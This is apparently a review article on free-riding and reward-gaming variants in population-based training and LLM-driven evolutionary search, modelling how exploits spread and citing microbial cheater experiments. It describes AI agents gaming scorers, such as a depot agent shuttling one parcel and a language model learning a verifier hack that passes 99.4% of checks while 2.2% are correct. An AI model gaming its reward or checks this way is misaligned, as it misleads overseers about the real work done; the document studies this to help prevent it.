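# Free-riding and reward-gaming variants in population-based training of AI agents

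## How population-based training works and what counts as cheating in it

Population-based training (PBT) is a method of training machine-learning systems in which many models learn in parallel and are scored as they learn, with altered copies of the best periodically replacing the worst. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as a way to find good training settings. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. How well it learns depends on settings that someone has to choose in advance, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Finding good settings had meant training one network many times, or training many networks and keeping one. PBT searches for them within a single training run.

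This kind of selection spreads whatever scores well. Usually that is skill at the task, but it can also be a trick that exploits the scorer or a habit of relying on other members of the population to do the work.

### The PBT loop

Every member of the population carries weights, written θ, and settings, written h. Members that differ in something their copies inherit are variants. In PBT the difference lies in weights or settings; in other systems it can lie in a prompt or a piece of code. Jaderberg and colleagues build the algorithm from five operations, which each member runs for itself:

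1. `step` makes one update to the weights by gradient descent (small corrections in the direction that improves a training objective), using the member's current settings.
2. `eval` measures how well the member now performs.
3. `ready` checks whether the member has trained long enough since its settings last changed.
4. `exploit` compares the member with the rest of the population and, if it is doing badly, overwrites its weights and settings with those of a better one.
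5. `explore` alters the copied settings, and training resumes.

`eval` returns the member's fitness, the score that decides which variants get copied. This score may differ from what the designer wants. In the reinforcement-learning version, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, fitness was the agent's mean reward over its last ten episodes, or complete runs of the task. The selection interval, the gap before an agent was again ready to copy, was between one and ten million steps of experience. For machine translation, it was 2,000 training steps. The interval's length can change which agents are selected, since a behaviour that brings rewards late may have brought none by the time of scoring.

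The main rule for `exploit` is truncation selection, which replaces a fixed bottom fraction of the population with copies from a fixed top fraction. Jaderberg and colleagues set both fractions at 20%, so an agent in the bottom fifth copies one drawn at random from the top fifth, while the middle three fifths continue training as before. Selection depends only on rank, and an agent that leads narrowly is as likely to be copied as one that leads by a factor of ten. `explore` then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8.

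Other versions soften or delay the selection. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) analyses a version in which the chance of copying an agent is proportional to exp(F), where F is the agent's fitness, so one extra point of fitness makes an agent about 2.7 times as likely to be copied. This version picks the agents to replace at random, regardless of their scores. *IMPALA* (2018), a large-scale reinforcement-learning system, ran without selection for its first 20 million frames, because very rapid early adaptation reduces diversity. After that, an agent copied a randomly chosen rival only if the rival's score was more than five percentage points higher. *IMPALA* also perturbed settings whether or not an agent had copied, whereas the original algorithm perturbs them only after a copy.

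In PBT as first published, members update asynchronously. Each one reads the others' scores and saved weights from a shared store whenever it becomes ready. Describing selection in "rounds" is therefore a simplification, but it makes it easier to reason about what spreads through the population.

### What copying the weights changes

In PBT, `exploit` copies an agent's weights as well as settings such as its learning rate, and the weights determine how the agent behaves. Two agents with identical settings can learn different habits because exploration is partly random. If PBT copied only settings, selection could favour a habit only to the extent that some setting made it more likely. Copying the weights lets selection favour the habit directly. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes this point by distinguishing a fast inner loop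 of gradient descent from a slow outer loop of scoring and copying, which in PBT can select directly for weights that produce a particular behaviour.

*Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) uses a variant of population-based training in which agents copy only learned behaviour from one another. Nine agents train in parallel, and an agent that does significantly worse than a randomly chosen rival copies the rival's weights but keeps its own settings.

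PBT also lets training and selection pull on different quantities. Gradient descent needs an objective that it can differentiate; `eval` has no such restriction and need not match the training objective. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. The score is

Q(θ) = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²),

while gradient descent has access only to

Q̂(θ | h) = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²).

With h = (1, 0), training improves θ₀ and leaves θ₁ unchanged. Selection uses Q, so it still responds to both. The paper presents this as a strength, because designers often care about a metric that they cannot train on directly. But it defines Q as the metric the designer truly cares about, which assumes that the score matches what the designer wants. Cheating on the scorer exploits differences between the two.

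### Search with a language model and an archive

A second family of methods keeps selection but does not use gradient descent. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines an evolutionary coding agent as having four parts: a task with an executable evaluator, a population or archive of programs, one or more language models that write changes to those programs, and a procedure for choosing which programs feed the next generation. The archive stores past variants, and the search draws parents from it.

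The best-known example is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The search begins with a few simple programs. A language model receives some of the better-scoring ones and writes modified versions. The evaluator, usually code that the user supplies, runs each new program within a time limit and returns a score, and the higher-scoring programs become the basis for later ones. *EvoMaestro* (2026) distinguishes mutation, in which the model edits one parent, from crossover, in which it combines ideas from two or more. Both kinds of edit are deliberate, so a language model that reads feedback from the evaluator can write an edit meant to exploit the evaluator, which is not possible when the only change is to multiply a learning rate by 1.2.

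The variants can also be prompts, as in *GEPA* (2025). Its sampler favours prompts that lead on more tasks, so a prompt that is best on a few unusual tasks can still be selected even if its average score is poor. *AdaGEPA* (2026) describes the rest of the cycle. The parent runs on a small batch of tasks, a language model reads the results and revises one component of the prompt, and the resulting child runs on the same batch. A child that passes this check gets a full evaluation and joins the pool.

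In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the variants are coding agents that rewrite their own code while their underlying language model stays fixed. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. New agents enter the archive if they run and can still edit code, even if they score worse than their parents, and every archived agent has some chance of being selected.

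PBT, by contrast, overwrites its low-performing members. The difference is one of degree, because some archives have a size limit and also delete entries. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a program database that ranks its entries by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when it is full.

### Two kinds of cheating variant

Suppose forty agents learn to move parcels in a simulated depot, and the scorer adds a point whenever a parcel crosses the loading-bay door. One agent learns to carry one parcel back and forth through the door. It delivers nothing but gets the top score, so PBT copies it. This agent is a reward-gaming variant, meaning it raises its score by exploiting the scorer or the task setup instead of doing the intended task. In the wider literature, this behaviour is called specification gaming or reward hacking.

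Nearly every proxy reward leaves room for gaming. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (every possible rule for choosing actions, including random ones), two reward functions can meet this condition only in trivial cases, such as when one of them is constant. The theorem covers the whole set, but forty agents explore only a tiny part of it and may never come across a policy that games the score.

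In the next version of the example, the scorer has been repaired to count only real deliveries, and the agents work in teams of five around a conveyor belt that keeps jamming. If nobody clears the jams, each agent delivers ten parcels. An agent that regularly clears jams gives every member of its team, including itself, three extra deliveries, but loses five of its own in the time it takes.

| Clearers in the team | Score of a clearer | Score of a non-clearer | Team total |
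|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | – | 100 |
| 4 | 17 | 22 | 90 |
| 3 | 14 | 19 | 80 |
| 2 | 11 | 16 | 70 |
| 1 | 8 | 13 | 60 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 50 |

The clear belt is a public good, a benefit that some members of a group work to produce and all members receive. The agent that never clears jams is a free-riding variant because it benefits from what others contribute without sharing the effort. Ecologists call an organism that does this a cheat or cheater, and *The evolution of cheating in viruses* defines cheats the same way. Krueger and colleagues, however, use "cheating" for an algorithm that changes the task instead of solving it, which is closer to reward gaming. Below, "cheater" keeps its ecological meaning and "cheating variant" covers both kinds.

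The two kinds need different analysis. The parcel-shuttling agent earns the same score whatever the other thirty-nine agents do, though its rank depends on their scores and its advantage disappears once they all shuttle too. Its score and its rivals' scores are nearly enough to predict whether it will spread, and the remedy is a better scorer. In the depot, the scorer records exactly what each agent delivered, and the free-rider still comes out ahead of its teammates. But its score falls from 22 to 10 as clearers disappear. This is frequency dependence, where a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are.

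Free-riding need not limit itself as it spreads. In the table, the scores of both types fall together, and the free-rider keeps a lead of five in every mixed team. *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria* notes that selection in the simplest public-goods case does not depend on how common each type is. That result holds only if each contribution adds the same amount, as in the depot, or if selection is weak. When a group needs a minimum contribution before anyone benefits, cheats lose relative fitness as they become common, because more of them land in groups that fall short.

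Two features of the design can reverse the free-rider's advantage without any change to the scorer. One is the level of selection, meaning whether individuals or whole groups are scored and copied. If PBT ranked teams by their totals, the team of five clearers would win with 100. The other is assortment, the tendency of similar variants to be grouped. If clearers worked only with clearers, each would score 20 against the free-riders' 10, and individual selection would favour them. The ecological counterpart of assortment is relatedness. According to *War and peace*, a review of social interactions in infections, cheats can proliferate when relatedness is low and the benefits of cooperation go to everyone indiscriminately.

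Free-riding of this sort also requires variants to act in the same environment. In ordinary PBT on a single-agent task, members share scores and saved weights but act in separate copies of the environment, so none can free-ride on another's effort. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), the training system instead draws five agents at a time from a population of 50 to play an episode together. Archive-based search allows free-riding in a less obvious way. In one mode of AlphaEvolve, Georgiev and colleagues explain, each new program starts from the best mathematical object found so far and tries to improve it. An evaluator that scored only the final object, and not the gain over the starting one, would give full credit to a program that returned the stored object unchanged, and that program would be both gaming the scorer and free-riding.

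### Arising, spreading and taking over

Whether a cheating variant arises in a population, whether it spreads and whether it takes over are separate questions, and evidence about one may not answer the others.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would adopt it given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner actually does it. Their example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It could do better by driving away users who are hard to predict, so the incentive is present. A learner that optimises each prediction separately gets no training signal from that effect, but an outer loop that scores the recommender after the audience has changed does. The outer loop can only choose among behaviours that some member of the population already shows, and since `explore`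 doesn't change the weights, those behaviours have to come from gradient training. In archive-based search, they come from a language model's edits.

A variant spreads when its share of the population grows over successive rounds of selection. Under the 20% rule, a rare variant has to reach the top fifth on a noisy score to be copied, and in the middle of the ranking it neither gains nor loses copies. A growing share alone is weak evidence of selection, because if the training reward has the same flaw as the fitness score, every agent in the depot could learn to shuttle parcels independently. Distinguishing selection from independent learning requires a record of which agents copied which, or a comparison population that trains without selection.

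Takeover is the point at which descendants of one variant make up the whole population, which biologists call fixation. A variant can spread without taking over, as when free-riders stop spreading at a proportion where they do no better than contributors. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that each copy comes from a single other member, so the number of founding lineages can only fall and should eventually reach one. This happens even if all the agents are equally good, so anyone modelling takeover has to compare a cheating variant against that baseline. Even after takeover, the population may not share the founder's behaviour, because copies keep training and may lose what they inherited.

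A later variant cannot fully take over an archive that never deletes anything, because its ancestors stay there. The nearest equivalent is the share of new variants that descend from it. But a cheating variant can do damage even if it is never copied. PBT returns the weights with the highest score in the population, and *GEPA* returns the prompt with the highest average score, so a reward-gaming variant that appears just before the end of a run can become the final product.

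## Mathematical models of how cheaters spread

Reward gaming is simpler to model than free-riding. An exploit's advantage, its starting share of the population and the selection rule are enough to predict how fast it takes over. A model of free-riding also has to specify which agents work together and for how long.

### A constant advantage

Most models of selection start from the replicator equation:

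dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, fᵢ is its fitness, and f̄ is the population's average fitness. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below.

Now let a reward-gaming variant with share x compete with an honest variant, and let the gaming variant's fitness be higher by a constant amount s. The equation reduces to

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x)

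This is logistic growth, which traces an S-shaped curve. The variant's share of the population grows almost exponentially while it is rare, fastest when it reaches one half, and then more slowly as fewer honest agents remain to displace. The ratio of gaming to honest agents is simpler to follow because it grows as e^(st) throughout.

*The success of artificial selection for collective composition* (Lee, Shou and Park, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to groups of fast-growing and slow-growing cells. At the paper's growth rates, the ratio of fast to slow cells rises by about 15% in each growth cycle. In one cycle, a group that starts with 50% fast cells reaches 53.6%, while one that starts with 10% reaches 11.4%. The same growth advantage therefore changes a group's composition most when the two types are about equal in number, which matters later for attempts to hold the fast type back.

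### Takeover under truncation selection

The replicator equation assumes a large population in which each variant's share changes smoothly, but PBT usually has a few dozen agents. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) describes a version of PBT that replaces 25% of the agents at each selection step.

With 32 agents, the bottom eight copy the top eight. Assume for simplicity that each of the top eight gets copied exactly once. One agent finds an exploit that puts it at the top of the ranking, and its copies rank at the top too because they inherit its weights. The number of exploiting agents after each round is then

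1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32

The number of exploiters doubles in each of the first three rounds, reaching eight. Exploiters then fill the top quarter and supply every copy, so their number rises by eight per round until they make up the whole population after six rounds in total.

This calculation does not depend on the size of the exploit's advantage. If an agent's expected number of copies were instead proportional to its score, an exploit that scored 10% more than honest play would raise the ratio of exploiters to others by 10% per round. Going from 1:31 to 31:1 would then take about 72 rounds.

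PBT normally chooses which agents to copy at random from the top group. With eight draws from a top group of eight that includes one exploiter, the chance that no agent copies the exploiter in the first round is (7/8)⁸, or 34%. Being missed only delays the exploiter's spread, because PBT overwrites the bottom of the ranking, and an agent that stays at the top survives until another agent copies it. A noisy score makes the exploiter's survival less certain, because one unlucky evaluation can drop it into the bottom quarter.

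A larger population delays takeover only modestly under the 20% rule of Jaderberg and colleagues, where the same counting gives seven rounds for 40 agents and twelve for 1,000. Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms call this quantity the takeover time. *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) defines it as the time the best solution needs to colonise the population when selection is the only operator. According to *Genetic Algorithms and the Search for Viable String Vacua* (2014), takeover time in a population of size N typically grows as N log N when the chance of breeding is proportional to fitness, but only as log N when members compete in tournaments. Truncation selection, like a tournament, uses only the members' rank.

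Treating copying as the only operator is a big assumption for PBT, because agents also keep training between rounds. Copying alone would take six rounds to spread the exploit through the population if the exploit kept ranking highest.

A six-round takeover can finish only if the exploit appears by round 14 of a 20-round run, or by round 994 of a 1,000-round run. If the population has a one-in-a-thousand chance per round of first finding the exploit, it will do so in time in 1.4% of the short runs and 63% of the long ones. Most of the difference comes from having more chances to find the exploit. If both runs contain the same total amount of training, divided into different numbers of rounds, the chances of discovery are closer. The takeover then occupies 30% of the 20-round run and 0.6% of the 1,000-round run.

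Run length matters in another way when selection responds to the size of an advantage. Under proportional copying, an exploit that gives a 1% advantage multiplies the ratio of exploiters to others by 1.22 over 20 rounds and by about 21,000 over 1,000. If one agent in 32 starts with the exploit, exploiters make up 3.8% of the population after 20 rounds and more than 99.8% after 1,000. A 20-round experiment could easily miss such an exploit.

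### Selection among one model's answers

The replicator equation can also describe the training of a single model, with xᵢ as the probability that the model gives an answer of type i. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive equations of this kind for GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to a prompt, scores them and makes the above-average ones more likely. The scores come from a verifier, an automatic check such as a set of tests for a piece of code, and the verifier makes mistakes. Let J be the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In the simplest case, with one type of correct answer and one of wrong answer, the probability p of a wrong answer changes as

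dp/dt = −η(J/σ)·p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise in the verifier only slows this down. If J is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python problems with artificial scoring errors, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell according to the sign of J.

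That is reassuring about random mistakes but much less so about exploits, because the base model gives every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. Consider a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers and 100% of answers that use one particular trick. While the trick is rare, J stays close to 0.8. But the trick has the highest fitness of the three types, so the replicator equation predicts that it will eventually replace the other two. The trick must already be present for this to happen, because the equation keeps a type with zero probability at zero.

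Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse tricks of this kind directly. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or training on the results of automatic checks.) They divide answers into correct ones, hacks (wrong answers that the verifier accepts) and rejected ones. Let p now stand for the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and let q be the hacked share, the fraction of accepted answers that are hacks. The model's true success rate is p(1 − q). Training pushes p up, but p and q can rise together, and true success falls whenever

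p·(dq/dt) > (1 − q)·(dp/dt)

The left side is the success lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the success gained because more answers are acceptable.

Whether the hacked share grows depends on how the model's weights connect the three kinds of answer. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected answers, meaning the directions in which to change the weights to make each kind more likely. With all three kinds present, Moya and colleagues prove that the hacked share grows exactly when

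(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, which they call correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. The second term, hack bias, is never negative and grows with q for given gradients, because hacks contribute more to the training signal as they make up a larger share of the rewarded answers.

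The condition is simplest when the model has just three answers, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable number for each. The leakage is then −1 and the bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if it already exceeds one half, and the accepted answer that starts out more common takes over. Rad and colleagues likewise find that, among equally rewarded answers, GRPO converges on the one that was most probable at the start. In a real network the answers share weights, and leakage can favour hacks even when their share starts below one half. In simulations by Moya and colleagues on simple one-choice tasks, true success rose throughout when the hacked share began at 0.1, rose and then fell when it began at 0.3, and fell throughout when it began at 0.5.

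They also tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The model had seen examples of the hack before this training, and the hint made copying easy. The results therefore demonstrate the mechanism but are little evidence of how often it would arise unprompted.

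Moya and colleagues prove that a training run with hacks and one without can produce identical records, because nothing in the record depends on which accepted answers are actually correct. More data from the same verifier therefore would not have revealed the hacks. Independent auditing helped. When they checked a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to correct the training updates, 95.2% of test answers were correct.

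The proofs assume that the verifier is fixed and never rejects a correct answer, and that training follows the exact gradient. They concern one model's answers and involve no population, ranking or copying. In PBT, they would apply to the training each agent does between selection rounds.

### Rewards that change from round to round

The models so far assume that a gaming variant has the same advantage in every round. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, drop that assumption and model a real population of copies of an agent, which they call a lineage. In each generation, every copy chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment then rewards one of the two choices, the same one for every copy. Copies that made the rewarded choice leave m copies each, and the rest leave none.

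Say the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations. A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of reward. But a lineage in which every copy does so dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which happens after five generations on average. If a share f of the lineage chooses the task, its long-run growth rate is

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

The long-run growth rate is highest at f = 0.8, where the lineage's choices are split in the same proportions as the environment's rewards. Each copy then earns a reward only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). With m = 2, this lineage grows by about 21% per generation in the long run, while one that splits its choices evenly does not grow at all.

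The result depends on all the copies getting the same random draw. If each copy's draw were independent, the lineage would grow fastest by always choosing the task. When all copies get the same draw half the time, Brennan and colleagues put the best share at 0.88.

The important case for reward gaming is a setting called a sandbox, where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. The scorer rewards the task choice every time, so selection favours lineages that always make it, whatever objectives their designers gave them. In other settings, these lineages die out the first time conduct is rewarded.

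Brennan and colleagues then let agents learn by counting which choice the environment rewarded in each situation. With a neutral starting assumption, 100 experiences in which the task choice never earned a reward bring its probability down to about 1%. Ten sandbox rounds raise it to about 10%, and 100 raise it to 50%. Longer experience takes proportionally longer to reverse, but violations return well before the reversal is complete. The same shift can happen without any learning. If many lineages have fixed habits that start with a suitable spread, selection among them moves the population average by exactly the same counting rule.

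The copies in this model do not affect one another's rewards, so none of them can free-ride. The model also assumes that a single choice decides whether a copy survives, whereas PBT scores agents over several episodes, which averages out some of the shared luck. PBT also keeps the population at a fixed size, and if every agent fails in a round, it ranks the failed agents and continues. The extinction result therefore applies poorly to PBT, while the sandbox result applies better because it requires only a choice that the scorer always rewards.

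### The public goods game

The standard model of free-riding is the public goods game. In the version given by Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, each of n players contributes an amount aᵢ between 0 and 1 to a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor k and divides it equally:

payoffᵢ = (k/n)·Σaⱼ − aᵢ

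A player gets back k/n for each unit it contributes. If k/n is below 1, contributing nothing is the best choice whatever the others do. If k is above 1, everyone does better when all contribute than when nobody does. The parcel depot is this game with n = 5 and k = 3. An agent that clears jams gives up five deliveries to create fifteen, and receives three of them.

If teams form at random from a large population, a clearer scores two fewer parcels than a free-rider on average. It loses five, regains three, and gets the same help from teammates as a free-rider does. The gap stays at two however many clearers there are, so the replicator equation again gives logistic growth. As free-riders take over, the average score falls from 20 to 10.

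The outcome changes if one clearer is enough for the whole team. Suppose a working belt gives every member ten extra parcels, and each agent that clears it loses five. A free-rider misses the benefit only if all four teammates are also free-riders, which has probability (1 − x)⁴ when x is the share of clearers. The two types do equally well when 10(1 − x)⁴ = 5, at x ≈ 0.16. Clearers do better below that share and free-riders do better above it, so free-riders spread until they make up about 84% of the population.

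That balance assumes that each type spreads according to its average score. If PBT instead ranked agents on a single episode and used truncation selection, the top quarter would consist entirely of free-riders with a clearer on their team, and the bottom quarter entirely of free-riders without one. Free-riders would copy only other free-riders, so any share of clearers between about 8% and 24% would stay the same.

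These models also assume that behaviour spreads only by copying, whereas PBT agents learn between copies. Zheng and colleagues report that in one set of grid simulations, agents using Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, began to cooperate at a substantially lower k/n than agents that copied their neighbours. Models that include only copying may therefore overstate how readily free-riders spread.

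### Hamilton's rule

Random teams are the worst case for contributors, apart from teams that deliberately separate them. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how much assortment it takes to reverse the free-rider's advantage. Contributing spreads when

rb > c

where c is the net cost to the contributor, b is the total benefit to others, and r is relatedness. In this setting, r measures how much likelier a contributor's teammates are to be contributors than a free-rider's teammates are.

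In the original depot, c is two parcels and b is twelve, three for each of four teammates. Clearing therefore spreads if r exceeds 1/6. If one team in six consisted of copies of a single agent and the rest formed at random, clearers and free-riders would do equally well. Designers of evolved robot teams can set r to 1 by building each team from clones.

PBT fills the population with copies, but that alone does not produce high relatedness (r). If teams form at random, a free-rider is as likely as a clearer to have clearers for teammates, so r stays near zero however similar the agents are overall.

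### Selection between groups and change within them

Hamilton's rule describes the effect of grouping at one moment. Over several generations the groups themselves change, and the Price equation keeps track of this at two levels:

Δx̄ = Cov(w, x)/w̄ + E(w·Δx)/w̄

Here x is the share of contributors in a group, w is the factor by which the group grows, and a bar denotes an average over groups, weighted by their size. The first term is selection between groups, which is positive when groups with more contributors grow more. The second term is the change within groups, which is negative when cheaters outgrow the contributors in their group. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* uses an equation of this form for bacteria that live in separate groups, mix together and then found new groups.

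In one example, two groups have ten members each. Group A starts with eight contributors and two cheaters, and group B with two contributors and eight cheaters. In every generation, contributors multiply by 1 + x − 0.2 and cheaters by 1 + x, where x is the share of contributors in their own group. The x term is the benefit everyone gets from living among contributors, and the 0.2 is the growth that contributors lose by contributing.

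| Generation | Contributors in A | Contributors in B | A's share of the population | Contributors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 78% | 17% | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 74% | 12% | 74% | 58% |
| 5 | 69% | 9% | 86% | 60% |
| 8 | 60% | 5% | 95% | 57% |
| 11 | 50% | 3% | 98% | 49% |

The contributors' share falls within both groups in every generation. Their share of the combined population still rises for five generations, because group A, which contains most of them, grows much faster than group B.

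This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. *Cooperation in microbial communities and their biotechnological applications* describes a well-known case from the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1970s. The graduate school admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the individual departments showed no bias against women. A larger share of the women had applied to the departments that were hardest to get into.

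The Price equation shows why the contributors' gain does not last. In the first generation, selection between groups adds 5.1 percentage points to the contributors' overall share, and change within groups subtracts 2.3. In the sixth, the two terms are +2.3 and −2.6, and the overall share starts to fall. By the eleventh, they are +0.4 and −3.4. Group A holds nearly the whole population by then, so outgrowing group B adds little to the contributors' share, while cheaters always outgrow contributors within group A.

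Powers, Heys and Watson (2012), in *How to Measure Group Selection in Real-world Populations*, found the same rise and fall in a simulated film of bacteria with no fixed group boundaries. Their cells gained fitness from the proportion of contributors nearby and lost some by contributing, much as in the example above. The overall share of contributors peaked after 14 generations. When Powers and colleagues spread the public good over the whole space, contributors declined steadily, even though the cells still grew in visible clusters. The relevant groups are those whose members share the benefit. Experiments with real microbes have given mixed results. *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation* cites Simpson's paradox in artificial groups of *E. coli* but no sign of it in small colonies of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

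Some biologists object that none of this requires selection between groups, since one can describe it all as selection on individuals whose fitness depends on their neighbours. Powers and colleagues agree that the individual description must work, and treat the two as different accounts of the same events. In PBT, a designer who ranks all the depot's agents together already rewards membership of a good team, because a clearer with three fellow clearers scores 17 and a free-rider in a team without clearers scores 10. Ranking agents only against their own teammates would remove that reward and leave the advantage that free-riders have within each team.

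### When to mix the groups

Suppose the two groups merge and their members then form new groups. If they merge after one generation, contributors make up 53% of the population at the start of the next cycle. Their share is 60% if the groups merge after five generations and 49%, a loss, after eleven. An intermediate interval gives the largest gain per mixing because the groups need time to grow apart in size, but cheaters spread inside them during that time.

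Mixing every generation would give a larger average gain, though, at 2.9 points per generation compared with 2.0 for mixing every fifth generation. This holds only if each mixing produces new groups as different as 80% and 20% contributors, which requires some source of variation between groups. If the merged population split into two groups with 60% contributors each, the groups would grow at the same rate and the cheaters would gain from the first generation on.

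Random sampling is one source of variation. Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2015), in *The Emergence of Cooperation from a Single Mutant during Microbial Life-Cycles*, model groups founded by n₀ randomly chosen individuals on average. Small founding groups vary more by chance, as small samples do. At the start of a cycle, the overall share of contributors changes at a rate proportional to

[b/n₀ − c(1 + bx)]·x(1 − x)

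where b is the growth benefit of living among contributors and c is the cost of contributing. With their values of b = 10 and c = 0.1, contributors gain at first from any starting share if groups have five founders. With 20 founders they gain only while they are below 40% of the population, and with 100 they never gain.

This early gain lasts only while the groups are growing quickly. If mixing comes much later, cheaters have taken over every group that contained any at the start, and contributors survive only in groups founded without cheaters. Those groups grow 9.9 times as large as the cheaters' groups, but they are rare unless contributors are already common. For an average of five founders, the formula in Melbinger and colleagues implies that contributors take over if they make up more than about 61% of the population and disappear if they make up less. The mixing interval can therefore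 determine whether contributors need a majority to survive. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019), a review, likewise treats the founding size and the time between mixings as the two main quantities that determine the outcome.

The success of cooperators also depends on how long the benefit of cooperation lasts. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* compares simulated bacteria that cooperate only to grow faster with others whose cooperation lets the group expand into new territory. If cooperation only speeds up growth and the groups reach their maximum size before mixing, cooperators lose at any level of relatedness. Expansion gives the group a lasting advantage, and longer competitions do not change the result. A training designer would want to know whether a contribution gives a team a head start that other teams eventually make up or a permanently higher score.

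A population crash can also restore variation between groups. In the model of *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, the spread of cheaters reduces the public good, and the population shrinks. Group composition then varies more, and some groups consist only of cooperators. These groups restart the growth of the whole population. PBT has no equivalent crash, because it fills every vacant place and keeps the population at full size while free-riders spread.

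Deliberately selecting whole groups still requires variation among them. Lee and colleagues simulated ten groups of 1,000 cells, picked the group whose mix of fast and slow growers was closest to a target, and founded all ten new groups from it. They could not hold the fast growers at 50%, because growth adds 3.6 percentage points to their share before the next selection. Chance differences between new groups have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points at that share, so the group with the fewest fast growers starts only roughly 2.4 points below the average. They could hold the fast growers at 10%, where growth adds less, but only if the starting share was already low. Larger founding groups made the fast growers harder to control, because the groups differed less from one another.

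## Cheaters in microbial communities and self-copying programs

Breeders can select whole groups as well as individuals. *Artificially selecting microbial communities* (Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and Mitri, 2019) describes an experiment on hens, which can become so aggressive in shared cages that many die. The breeders scored whole groups on egg production and survival together, and bred from the best groups. Over the generations, survival rose and aggression fell.

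Microbiologists have tried the same approach with communities of microbes, with much less consistent results. In artificial community selection, each round begins with newborn communities, which are small samples of cells in separate containers. These grow for a set maturation time. The experimenter then measures how well each one does a useful task, such as breaking down a pollutant, and uses the best to seed the next round.

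Maturation time corresponds to the selection interval in PBT, but microbes reproduce many times within it. A cell that skips the useful work can often grow faster than its neighbours, so its descendants become a larger share of the population with every division. The experimenter can select against them only once per round.

### Late transfers in the chitin experiment

Chitin is the tough material in shrimp shells. Bacteria that feed on it make enzymes called chitinases, which work outside the cell and release sugar into the water. Cells that make no chitinase can absorb this sugar too, so the enzymes are a public good.

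In *Understanding microbial community dynamics to improve optimal microbiome selection*, Wright, Gibson and Christie-Oleza (2019) grew 30 small cultures of marine microbes on chitin. At the end of each round they measured chitinase activity, pooled the three most active cultures and used the mixture to start 30 new ones. In a control line, they followed the same steps but picked the three cultures at random.

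Wright and colleagues began with nine-day rounds because activity had peaked after nine days in a preliminary trial. After 14 transfers the selected line had barely improved, and in nine of the 14 it did worse than the control. Daily measurements then showed that activity was peaking on day 4 and had fallen below the control's level by day 9. They started a parallel line with four-day rounds. Its activity was higher for two transfers and then stalled. More daily measurements showed activity almost nine times as high on day 2 as on day 4.

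Wright and colleagues conclude that the communities had become faster at breaking down chitin, so a schedule that suited the first round was too slow for later ones. Measuring late can also lead to selecting the wrong cultures, because a slow culture still near its peak on day 9 may outscore a fast one that peaked days earlier.

Genetic sequencing showed that Gammaproteobacteria, the class that contained most of the chitin degraders, made up 73% of the bacteria during the first two days of the four-day cultures. Between day 1 and day 4, Clostridia rose from 0.1% to 13.5%, Bacteroidia from 2.8% to 22% and Alphaproteobacteria from 12% to 21%. Many of the bacteria that grew after the peak were probably cheaters, which can eat the released sugar but cannot break down chitin, or cross-feeders, which can do neither and live on other by-products. Wright and colleagues tested one cheater strain and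 one cross-feeder strain on chitin. Neither grew alone, but both multiplied more than a hundredfold when a chitin degrader was present.

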